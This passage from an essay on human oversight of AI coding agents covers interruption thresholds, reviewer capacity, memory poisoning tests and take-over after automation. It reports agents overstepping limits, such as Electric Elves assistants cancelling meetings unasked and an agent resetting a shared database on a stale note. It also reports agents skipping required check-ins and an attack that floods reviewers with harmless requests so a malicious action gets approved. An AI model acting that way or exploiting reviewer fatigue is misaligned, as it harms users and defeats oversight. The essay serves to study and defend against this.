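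But the same data also show less checking. The researchers put each developer's actions in order and compared the shares of agent execution, monitoring and control. A rise in the share of execution necessarily lowers the combined share of monitoring and control. Some of the early checking may also have been curiosity about a new tool.

To tell earned trust from reduced vigilance, we need to know how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them the developer catches, and the deployment study measured neither. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks and the developer catches 80% of these, so that 2% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. If the agent improves and makes a serious mistake in only 5% of tasks, but the developer now catches only 40% of them, the share of tasks with an undetected mistake rises to 3%, even though the developer is right that the agent has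 become more reliable.

Vaithilingam and colleagues found that people sometimes check less than they think they do. Eight of their 12 participants said they did not trust AI to make changes unless they verified them. Yet five participants skipped parts of the document that the conflict-finding tool had not flagged. With ChatGPT's editor, the AI failed to find any conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of those, participants accepted the result without checking further.

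MemoSync could encourage the same habit. A developer who returns to a clean audit may reasonably move on, but the audit would not flag an agent that followed a false note. The developer who was writing a paper caught a problem because the audit flagged it. If the agent had reset a shared database because of the stale note, there might have been no violation to report.

Planting false notes would be a direct test. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) did this with agents alone, inserting passages that were helpful, plausible but wrong, or unrelated into their contexts. The passages appeared only at the first decision, at every decision, or only after the agent had begun to act, to test whether a bad memory changed the agent's actions and whether the agent recovered.

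A similar study with developers could put a false note into a disposable copy of their project and record whether they removed it before the agent acted on it. Some participants should encounter the note on their first day and others after several weeks, and the system should warn only some of each group. If developers delegated more after several weeks but still caught as many false notes, their trust would have some basis. If they caught fewer, especially of the notes the system didn't flag, they would be delegating more at least partly because they had become less vigilant.

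## When the agent should stop and ask

Several developers who used MemoSync for a week wanted fewer requests for confirmation. This would save them time, but skipping a question could do serious damage if the agent is about to act on the stale database note. The agent therefore needs a rule for deciding which questions justify an interruption. The basic rule dates from the 1990s, when researchers applied it to much simpler software.

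### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists 12 principles for software that shares work with its user. Several concern interruptions. The software should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, ask when that uncertainty matters, pick a good moment, and make wrong guesses easy to dismiss. Horvitz's example is LookOut, an assistant that read incoming email and helped schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

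The choice depends on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let $A$ stand for acting, $G$ for the user having the goal that the action serves, $p$ for the probability of $G$, and $u$ for the value of an outcome. Then the expected utilities of acting and not acting are

$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G) \quad\text{and}\quad p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G).$$

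Setting the two equal gives the threshold above which the software should act:

$$p^* = \frac{h}{h + b}, \quad h = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G), \quad b = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G).$$

Here $h$ is the harm done by an unwanted action and $b$ is the benefit of a wanted one. The more harmful a mistake would be, the more certain the software must be before it acts.

Asking is a third option, with its own expected utility. Suppose the coding agent is considering resetting the test database. The invented figures below show the minutes of work lost in each case, assuming the developer always gives the right answer.

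| Agent's choice | Developer would want the reset | Developer would not want it |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Reset the database | 0 | 240 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 |
| Fix the tests another way | 10 | 0 |

Without the option to ask, the agent should reset the database only if $p$ is above 240/250, or 96%. Asking is better than avoiding the reset when $10p > 2$, which means $p$ is above 20%. It is better than resetting immediately when $240(1-p) > 2$, which means $p$ is below about 99.2%. The agent should therefore ask unless it is nearly certain that a reset is fine or fairly sure that it isn't.

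The thresholds change with the user's situation. Unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, so the software should be more certain before it acts. The threshold falls when someone is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recommends doing less when uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, for example, it showed the whole week. A coding agent could similarly run the tests on a disposable copy of the database, where a mistake would do almost no harm, so it wouldn't need to ask.

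*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. The model lists what the user might want, assigns probabilities, and simulates the answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden of asking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks including guessing games, medical diagnosis and shopping. Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, it accounts for the stakes, so the same uncertainty can justify a question about a diagnosis but not one about an animal in a guessing game.

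None of this helps if the agent's probability is badly wrong. With the stale note in its context, the agent might estimate a 99.9% chance that a reset is acceptable. It would then skip the question without making any mistake in its arithmetic. A rule that relies on the agent's uncertainty catches only errors the agent has some reason to suspect.

### When nobody answers

If a user ignored LookOut's question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. This was harmless, because the user could still open the calendar by hand. An unanswered question is a bigger problem when other people are waiting for the decision.

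*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studied this problem with the Electric Elves, a set of software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, worked for one member of a research group and could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. Its hardest regular decision was whether to tell the other attendees that its user would be late for a meeting.

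The first version of Friday learned from examples when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to decide. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from its examples. A third volunteered its user for an unwanted presentation, and a fourth delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

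The solution was to plan a sequence of moves in advance. Scerri and colleagues call this sequence a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, $H$ gives the decision to the human, $A$ gives it to the agent, and $D$ gains time, for example by postponing the meeting. The strategy $H(5)A$ means that the agent asks, waits up to five minutes and then decides itself. $HDA$ adds a postponement before the agent takes over.

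The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to answer, and how much the delay costs. For a strategy that asks and takes back control at time $T$, the expected utility is

$$\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_A(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt.$$

$P(t)$ describes when the human is likely to respond, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and $W(t)$ is the loss from waiting until time $t$. The first part of the formula applies when the human answers in time, and the second applies when the agent decides alone.

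A fixed time limit fails because response times vary widely. Friday's users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, as the researchers assumed, a five-minute limit would leave the agent to decide alone 37% of the time when users are at their workstations and 92% of the time when they are on a handheld device.

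The researchers calculated the expected utility of four strategies for different meetings and locations. Some of the results appear below, in the model's units.

| Situation | Agent decides | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
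| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their direction matters. Asking was very useful when the user was nearby, but added nothing for a large meeting when the user was away and unlikely to answer in time. Postponing helped slightly in one case and did harm in others.

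Ten people used the improved system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating any of the first version's serious errors. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the designers were among the users and no comparison group kept the old version. Some people also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later retrospective, draws lessons about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

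Users could also set rules for the Friday agent, such as one that stopped it from acting without permission in the last five minutes before a meeting. Such a rule limits the damage if the estimates behind a strategy are wrong, much as a deny rule does in Claude Code.

The harm from waiting usually grows more slowly for a coding agent than when a room full of colleagues is kept waiting. Scerri and colleagues show that an agent should take back control only when the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of having the person decide. If the developer's answer could save 240 minutes of work and waiting only delays a bug fix, the agent should wait a long time before it resets the database. If it has to continue without an answer, it should choose an option it can undo, such as leaving the tests unfixed or working on a copy.

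### Working while a question waits

A coding agent can often do useful work while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can ask, search for the answer itself, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. If a search succeeds before the person replies, the agent withdraws its question.

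An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the person can answer while the work continues. Each failed search makes another one less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the project's records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 17% chance, and after two failures, the chance is 10%.

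When several agents have questions, answering one delays the others, so no ranking that scores each question separately is always optimal. Wang and colleagues developed a policy that estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut the total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

The model assumes that whatever a search finds is correct, which is false in the database example. If an agent asks whether it may reset the database and searches its memory while it waits for an answer, it will find the stale note and withdraw the question. An unverified note should therefore not be enough to cancel a question about an action that is hard to undo.

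### When to ask about a note

The agent could instead ask the developer to check the note itself, before it plans a reset. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for this. Let $q$ be the chance that the note is wrong, $c$ the chance that the developer notices if it is, $L$ the loss that a correction would avoid, and $K$ the cost of asking. The expected saving is $qcL$, so asking is worthwhile when

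$$q > \frac{K}{cL}.$$

Suppose a check takes two minutes and a correction would avoid 240 minutes of lost work. If the developer would catch half of all wrong notes, the agent should ask about any note with more than about a 1.7% chance of being wrong. If the developer would catch only a tenth of them, the threshold rises to about 8.3%.

The developer's knowledge therefore matters as much as the note's reliability. If the developer has never heard of the other team, $c$ may be close to zero. When $c$ is below 1/120, the threshold exceeds 100%, and asking this developer is never worth the two minutes. The agent would do better to ask someone who knows which teams use the database.

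The threshold depends just as much on the stakes. For a note about naming style that could waste five minutes if wrong, the threshold is 80% even if the developer catches half of all errors. The rule therefore supports skipping confirmations for simple preferences, as some MemoSync users wanted.

Showing several notes together can reduce the time a developer spends checking each one. If they can review six similar notes in the same two minutes, with the same chance of catching an error, an average error rate of about 0.28% per note is enough to justify the review. But a longer list may make each error harder to notice.

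An agent that trusts the note will underestimate $q$, so the estimate should come from outside the agent's reasoning, for example from how often notes of the same age and type have turned out to be wrong. The loss $L$ should count only harm that the agent would probably cause by using the note. The estimate of $K$ should include the time the developer needs to work out what the agent was doing, which may take longer than reading the question. The rule does not account for a developer deleting a correct note by mistake.

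Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that Horvitz's rule covers single decisions, while an agent's early mistake can spoil many later steps. In their model, a person who finds an error goes back to the last point they checked, looks for the first wrong step and corrects it, and the agent redoes the later steps. An algorithm then chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time.

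The researchers tested these checkpoints with 48 people who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checkpoints reduced the total time by about 29% when the error came early and by only 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

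Six of the seven trials each person completed contained an error, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. The advantage of catching early errors is still relevant to the stale note, which is wrong before the agent starts. The time savings also don't account for the most important harm, irreversible damage. In the study, the agent could always redo a faulty step, but redoing a reset won't recover another team's data. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

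### More questions can mean less protection

So far, the chance that the developer notices an error has been the same for every question. It may fall as questions accumulate. As an illustration, suppose that a developer who receives $n$ equally risky requests in a day catches each error with probability $c_0 e^{-n/k}$, where $c_0$ is the detection rate of a fresh reviewer and $k$ describes how quickly attention declines. The expected number of catches is

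$$q\,n\,c_0\,e^{-n/k}.$$

The number of errors the developer catches peaks at $n = k$ requests, because its derivative is proportional to $1 - n/k$. Further requests reduce that number. If $k$ is 20, a developer who receives 60 requests catches about 41% as many errors as one who receives 20.

The best number of requests is even lower after subtracting the time spent answering them. With a 5% chance of error per request, a fresh detection rate of 50%, and the same times of two and 240 minutes, the net time saved peaks at about nine requests a day rather than 20.

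These figures illustrate a possible mechanism and do not describe real developers. The peak depends on assuming that a heavy load makes people less attentive to every request, including the first. If attention declined only as the day went on, the early requests would still get a careful reading, and extra requests of equal risk would add fewer and fewer catches without reducing the total.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a different model, in which attention does decline over the sequence. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews reaches a capacity $C$. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches a floor of 20%:

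$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. Turan applied this to 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, of which Turan had labelled 83 as needing approval or a block. A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when reviewing everything |
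| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases, because the extra requests are mostly for actions the guard rates as safer, and they use up the reviewer's attention before they reach some of the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. With a review capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave a malicious one a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

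Turan did not test any people. The result follows from an assumed decline in attention, and Turan measured disagreement about which actions were risky by having language models play different kinds of reviewer. The best review rates also depend on a deliberately difficult set in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. The best share to review would probably be much lower in ordinary work, where far fewer actions are dangerous. The model gives a good reason to avoid pointless requests, but only data on real developers can show how many requests they can handle.

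A simple response is to cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited agents built on eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. The limits cut a measure of the user's effort by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions. The users were simulated, so the experiment measured the burden of the questions but not fatigue.

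The budget didn't apply to confirmations required by the service's policy. A coding agent needs a similar exception, or it might use its three questions on naming styles and have none left for the database. The researchers also tested an agent that reviewed its own questions and dropped any it could answer from its memory of the session or with its tools. This reduced the user's effort by another 13% with little loss in task score. But an agent that also checked its questions against its long-term memory could drop the one about the database, because the stale note appears to answer it.

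### Hedwig: learning when to check in

A single budget or threshold won't suit every developer. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to check in. They first surveyed 21 people who used coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Nine named outdated or incorrect context among their main concerns.

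Hedwig separates firm rules from preferences. It first checks each proposed action against hard constraints, such as a ban on editing a particular folder, which the harness enforces whatever the model writes. A small statistical model then scores the action using 13 features, including the size and type of the change, earlier approvals and denials, and whether the change affects security. The score determines what happens:

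- **Above 0.90:** Hedwig approves the action without notice and lists it in the session summary.
- **Between 0.20 and 0.90:** Hedwig approves the action and flags it for inspection afterwards.
- **Below 0.20:** Hedwig stops and asks the developer.

The middle range is very permissive for actions that are hard to undo. If a score of 0.25 meant a 25% chance that the developer would approve, Hedwig would take an action the developer would probably refuse. The score may not be an accurate probability, but the expected-utility rule would still set a much higher bar for deleting data than for renaming a variable. Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether an action is reversible, so a developer has to protect the database with a hard constraint.

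Each approval or denial updates the statistical model. Repeated approvals in one part of a project reduce later check-ins there, while denials increase them. The developer can inspect the learned preferences and revoke trust in one area without resetting the rest. But if a tired developer approves everything, Hedwig could start checking in less often. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which may help it detect careless approvals, but the researchers didn't test this.

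Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks that involved 11 file changes. They invented two developer profiles, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig learned each profile from 20 artificial decisions, replayed three times, while Claude Code received written rules in an instruction file. A language model judged which changes needed a check-in.

| Simulated developer | Agent | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins |
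| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

With the cautious profile, Claude Code missed two changes that its written rules explicitly required it to raise. This fits the earlier evidence that agents follow instruction files inconsistently. Hedwig caught both changes but asked more often than necessary with both profiles.

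This comparison is weak evidence. Each condition ran only once, and the difference for the cautious developer is only two changes. If both agents had been equally likely to make each needed check-in, chance would produce a gap this large in Hedwig's favour about one time in five. Hedwig's artificial history also contained repeated denials of the same general kind of change that the judge counted as needing a check-in. The test therefore shows that Hedwig can learn a simple pattern from clear examples, but not that it can learn the preferences of a real developer, who may be inconsistent or inattentive.

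The researchers also left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, because they appear regardless of the developer's preferences. A developer who used those prompts would have had a chance to stop the two missed changes. No real developers took part in the comparison, so it can't show whether people would read Hedwig's questions carefully or find them less tiring.

Learning from approvals also creates a new way for information to go stale. Suppose Hedwig's scoring covered database commands, and the developer had approved many resets while the database was disposable. Those approvals would raise the score for the next reset, even though another team had since begun to rely on the data. Correcting the note would not remove the approvals from the learned policy. The developer would also have to revoke the learned trust or add a hard constraint, and would first need to know that the other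 team was using the database.

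## What happens when a person takes control back

Suppose the developer leaves the agent to fix the failing tests and returns 40 minutes later, having just learned from a colleague that another team now uses the test database. The agent doesn't know this. It has also read files, run commands and written plans that the developer hasn't seen, and the developer needs to understand some of this work before correcting the note safely.

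People who supervise an automated task instead of doing it tend to lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. If the automation fails, they have to rebuild that understanding before they can take over well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In a 1995 experiment, participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system until it failed. The system had a larger role in some conditions than in others. Participants who had kept more control lost less situation awareness, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a switch from actively working out what to do to passively taking in the system's output.

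*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a design conundrum in which operators become less aware of what automation is doing, and less able to take over, as it becomes more reliable. Coding agents probably have the same effect, since a developer whose agent seldom needs help gets little practice at stepping in.

### More automation helps until it fails

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, discusses a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this trade-off, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included supervising drones, controlling air traffic and finding faults in simulated equipment. The analysts ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell,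 and 0 that it followed no consistent trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved results in normal operation but made recovery from a breakdown worse. The findings for workload and situation awareness are borderline, and individual experiments gave conflicting results. In two of them, awareness improved with more automation.

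Because the analysis uses ranks, it shows the direction of the effects but not their size. A correlation of −0.34 could reflect a loss of two seconds or two minutes. Most of the participants were students with little experience of the systems they were supervising.

In these experiments, people recovered by doing the task by hand after the automation had stopped. The developer's agent, however, keeps working, and its tests pass. The developer needs to find out what the agent has done because of one false belief and then redirect it, without having to take over the programming.

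### Gathering information and choosing actions

Automation researchers often divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A coding agent does all four. It reads the memory note and the test output, concludes that old records are causing the failures, decides to reset the database and runs the command.

The trade-off in the meta-analysis was strongest in the six experiments that compared automation that only supplied information with automation that chose the action. Their average correlation was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of the six seem to have measured recovery after a breakdown, so the recovery figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

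O'Hara and Higgins's review describes an experiment in which students dealt with faults in a simulated environmental control system, using one of three versions of an assistant. The first guided them through finding the fault. The second diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. The third also carried out its recommendation unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In the 10% of trials where the assistant provided no support, students who were used to receiving a diagnosis did worse than usual, while those who had received only guidance performed more consistently.

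Even students who had to carry out every recommendation themselves struggled. This suggests that a developer who approves each command at a prompt may still be out of the loop if the agent has done all the reasoning behind it.

People also seem to take control back more successfully when they have been doing some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people worked on a changing control task. Automating the execution of decisions helped while the system worked, but people recovered less well from a failure if they had taken no part in carrying out the task.

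Context selection belongs mainly to the stages of gathering information, as when the agent opens a file, and analysing it, as when the agent summarises a session. But the choice of context can nearly determine the action. If the agent has loaded a note that permits a reset, and no reasons against one, a reset becomes the obvious way to fix the tests.

Context editing reverses the division of labour in the experiments' less automated conditions, where the machine supplied information and the person chose what to do. A developer who edits the context adjusts the information, and the agent chooses what to do. None of the 18 experiments compared these two arrangements, so the meta-analysis can't show how well context editing keeps a person in the loop. It does suggest that developers will be better prepared to step in if they also make some of the decisions, for example by choosing between two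 ways to repair the tests.

Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict performance in complex work, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. Programming with an agent is probably complex in this sense, and developers can change how they work from one minute to the next. The experiments are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it will be for a particular team.

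### A fast response and a good one

Research on automated driving has measured take-overs most thoroughly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined take-over time as the time from a warning or a hazard to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

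Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to drivers' response time. Drivers responded a second faster the second time they had to take over.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Drivers who aren't in a hurry may use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. Some of the studies found that drivers with very little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their analysis measures how fast drivers took over, not how well, and argue that designers shouldn't automatically aim for a shorter take-over time.

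A driver can have their hands on the wheel before they know what is around them. In another experiment, 34 people watched traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then marked on a screen where the cars had been. Their estimates of the number of cars improved with longer clips, up to a length of somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, which is several times the average take-over time.

A developer can press the stop key in a second or two, much as a driver grabs the wheel, but stopping the agent quickly doesn't ensure that their next message will help. For example, they may type "Don't reset the database" and let the agent continue without realising that a script the agent wrote half an hour ago resets the database before every test run.

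### How long programmers take to resume work

A programmer takes much longer to rebuild an understanding of code than a driver takes to look around a road. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers, mostly recorded in 2005. A new session began whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes without activity. The researchers measured the time from each return to the first edit.

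The time before a programmer's first edit was under a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing, and more than half an hour in about 30%. Programmers don't spend all of this time remembering where they were, since they may be debugging something before they know what to change. In detailed recordings of 12 programmers, only 7.5% of sessions began with an edit before the programmer had visited any other part of the code. Those who looked elsewhere typically visited two to 12 places.

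Parnin and Rugaber (2012), in *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure*, put the usual recovery time in longer sessions at 15 to 30 minutes.

Cues can make returning to a task easier. Laboratory studies have found that people restart more quickly if the screen looks as they left it. Moving the mouse pointer away from the last button they clicked was enough to slow them down. Written notes help people remember what they intended to do more than they help them remember the details of what they were doing.

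The best evidence on programming comes from *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010). Its survey of 371 programmers found that they relied heavily on notes to resume their work. In a controlled experiment, some programmers also received an automatic record of their earlier activity, which either summarised it as a list of parts of the program or showed snippets of code in the order they had worked on them. Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those who had only notes. They strongly preferred the chronological snippets, although the experiment can't show whether they liked the order or the code.

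These programmers were returning to their own work, so a snippet could remind them of a decision they had made. A developer returning to an agent's work may never have seen the code, so a snippet showing a new database script would need some explanation, such as what the script does, when the agent wrote it and which note it relied on. MemoSync's citations and audits provide some of this information. Without it, developers returning to an agent's work may take longer to recover than the published times for interrupted programmers suggest.

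### When changing who is in control helps

Adaptive automation, a form of adjustable autonomy, changes the machine's share of the work during a task. The change may follow a request from the operator, a drop in their performance or a rise in their workload. Adaptive automation worked better than a fixed division of labour in several experiments that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm comes closest to mixed-initiative interaction. Students had to move the arm to a set position, which involved planning its path and adjusting cameras. The automation could help them avoid collisions and follow the path, either by giving guidance or by taking control. In one version, both the student and the system could change the level of help, and the student could override the system's changes. Students generally performed better and had a lower workload with this version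 than when the level of help was fixed, or when only the student or only the system could change it.

Students preferred changes they had requested over those the system made in response to their performance. They felt more in control, and the system's unexpected changes occasionally confused them. A study of drone supervision similarly found that operators performed better and were more confident when they decided on the changes themselves, but their workload increased.

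In another experiment, students supervised several drones and ground vehicles without automation, with constant help in recognising targets, or with adaptive help that began only when their performance dropped. They noticed more changes on a map and rated their workload lower with adaptive help than with constant help, but their situation awareness was about equally good with both.

The adaptive versions could have succeeded because they provided a better amount of help, but an experiment with brain recordings gives good evidence that timing matters too. Students tracked a moving target, and one group received help when the recordings indicated a high workload. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked the target best and reported the lowest workload.

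Help also has to suit the task. O'Hara and Higgins describe *What to Automate* (2013), a study in which students drove a simulated ground vehicle while looking for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive help did better than constant help when it supported the mental demands of the task. Poorly matched help was much less effective and sometimes increased workload.

Handovers can also harm performance. In a study of ground robots, this happened when the level of automation changed while operators were already very busy. One suggested remedy is to wait briefly before changing the level, so that the system doesn't react to a momentary rise in demand.

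A person can also keep control of one important decision throughout a task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots flew with no automation, partial automation or full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. A developer who always decides whether to run destructive database commands has a similar role, but this small experiment isn't evidence that they would judge those commands more accurately.

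Some evidence for adaptive automation is weaker than it first appears. In one drone study, performance improved by 50% when the system helped during periods of high workload. But the researchers compared this only with no help, so constant help might have worked equally well. Most experiments also tested normal operation rather than failures. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation helps operators recognise and recover from failures, but acknowledge that research on this is limited.

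For a coding agent, the best time for a handover is probably the end of a step, when no command is running and the harness can show what just changed. The developer should be able to ask for more or less control at any time. If the agent requests the handover, it should supply the information the developer needs to decide. For example, a developer deciding whether to allow a database command needs to know who uses the database, and a summary of code changes won't help.

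### When human control makes things worse

Taking control back doesn't always improve the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

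Adding AI tended to improve the outcome when people were better at the task than AI, but adding a person tended to make it worse when AI was better. Combinations of people and AI also did worse at making decisions than at creating things.

The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they tested an earlier generation of AI, and many gave people a single recommendation to accept or reject. Their average results won't carry over to current coding agents. But the results depended on how skilled the person was relative to the AI, which is a good reason to be selective about what to take back. A developer who rewrites the agent's test repair by hand may well make it worse. But the developer knows more than the agent about who uses the database, so they should supply that information and usually leave the programming to the agent.

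### Returning after 40 minutes

The developer in the example has one great advantage over a driver, because they can usually stop the agent while they catch up. If the chance of a reset at each step is $h$ and the agent takes $n$ more steps, the chance that it resets the database in that time is

$$1 - (1 - h)^n.$$

Suppose the agent takes a step every 20 seconds, with a 2% chance of a reset at each step. If the developer reads for ten minutes while the agent works, the agent takes 30 steps, and the chance of at least one reset is about 45%. The developer should therefore stop the agent before reading.

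A pause is less useful when the agent is partway through an action. Stopping the model may not stop a command already running, a helper agent or a scheduled script. Stopping halfway through a change to a live system may also leave that system in a worse state. In these cases, the person taking over may have limited time to act, like a driver taking back control of a car.

Once the agent has stopped, the developer needs answers to five questions.

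| Question | Where to look | Why the answer matters |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Is anything still running? | Running processes and helper agents | A script could reset the database during the pause |
| Has a reset already happened? | The database and its log | Correcting the note won't restore the data |
| Where else does the false assumption appear? | Plans, scripts, summaries and instructions to helpers | The agent could act on any of these after the note is gone |
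| Which changes depend on it? | Tests and code the agent has edited | Some may work only with an empty database |
| What may the agent do now? | The other team | The colleague's remark may be incomplete or out of date |

Reading the agent's entire context would take far too long, since 120,000 tokens take about six hours to read at 250 words a minute. An agent that takes a step every 20 seconds completes 120 steps in 40 minutes. A chronological list of those steps, with 15 words for each, would take about seven minutes to read. If only ten of the steps involved the database, reading those entries would take less than a minute.

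A shorter list is more likely to leave something out, such as a database reset inside a test script. The database log is a better source if it records deletions, because it includes them whatever command caused them. The agent's summary is a convenient place to start, but it isn't reliable evidence that the data is still there.

If the reset has already happened, the developer should keep the agent stopped, tell the other team and check for a backup before correcting the note. More test runs could add new records and make the old ones harder to restore.

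If the data is still there, the developer can first withdraw the agent's permission to delete it, in case they overlook a script or plan. They can then correct the note, reject the plan, remove any scripts that would carry it out, and tell the agent which tests need a different repair. For example, the agent may have changed a test to expect exactly three customers, which is true only right after a reset. If the developer corrects the note but not the test, the test will fail again, and the agent will have the same reason to empty the database.

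The other team might reply that the agent can use a separate copy of the database, or clear some tables but not others. A precise correction would then be more useful than a ban on all resets. Before the agent continues, the developer could also ask for its revised plan and check that it no longer depends on an empty database.

The developer could do all this only because a colleague happened to mention the other team. A car with conditional automation is supposed to warn its driver when it can't continue safely, but nothing would prompt a coding agent that relies on the stale note to warn the developer.

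## How much attention developers give to agents

A developer is more likely to notice the stale database note unprompted if they look at the agent's work often and read it carefully.

### What developers say they do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, and identifies four forms of oversight. Developers set limits before the agent starts, for example through instruction files and lists of forbidden actions. They also plan the task with the agent, monitor it in real time, and review the result.

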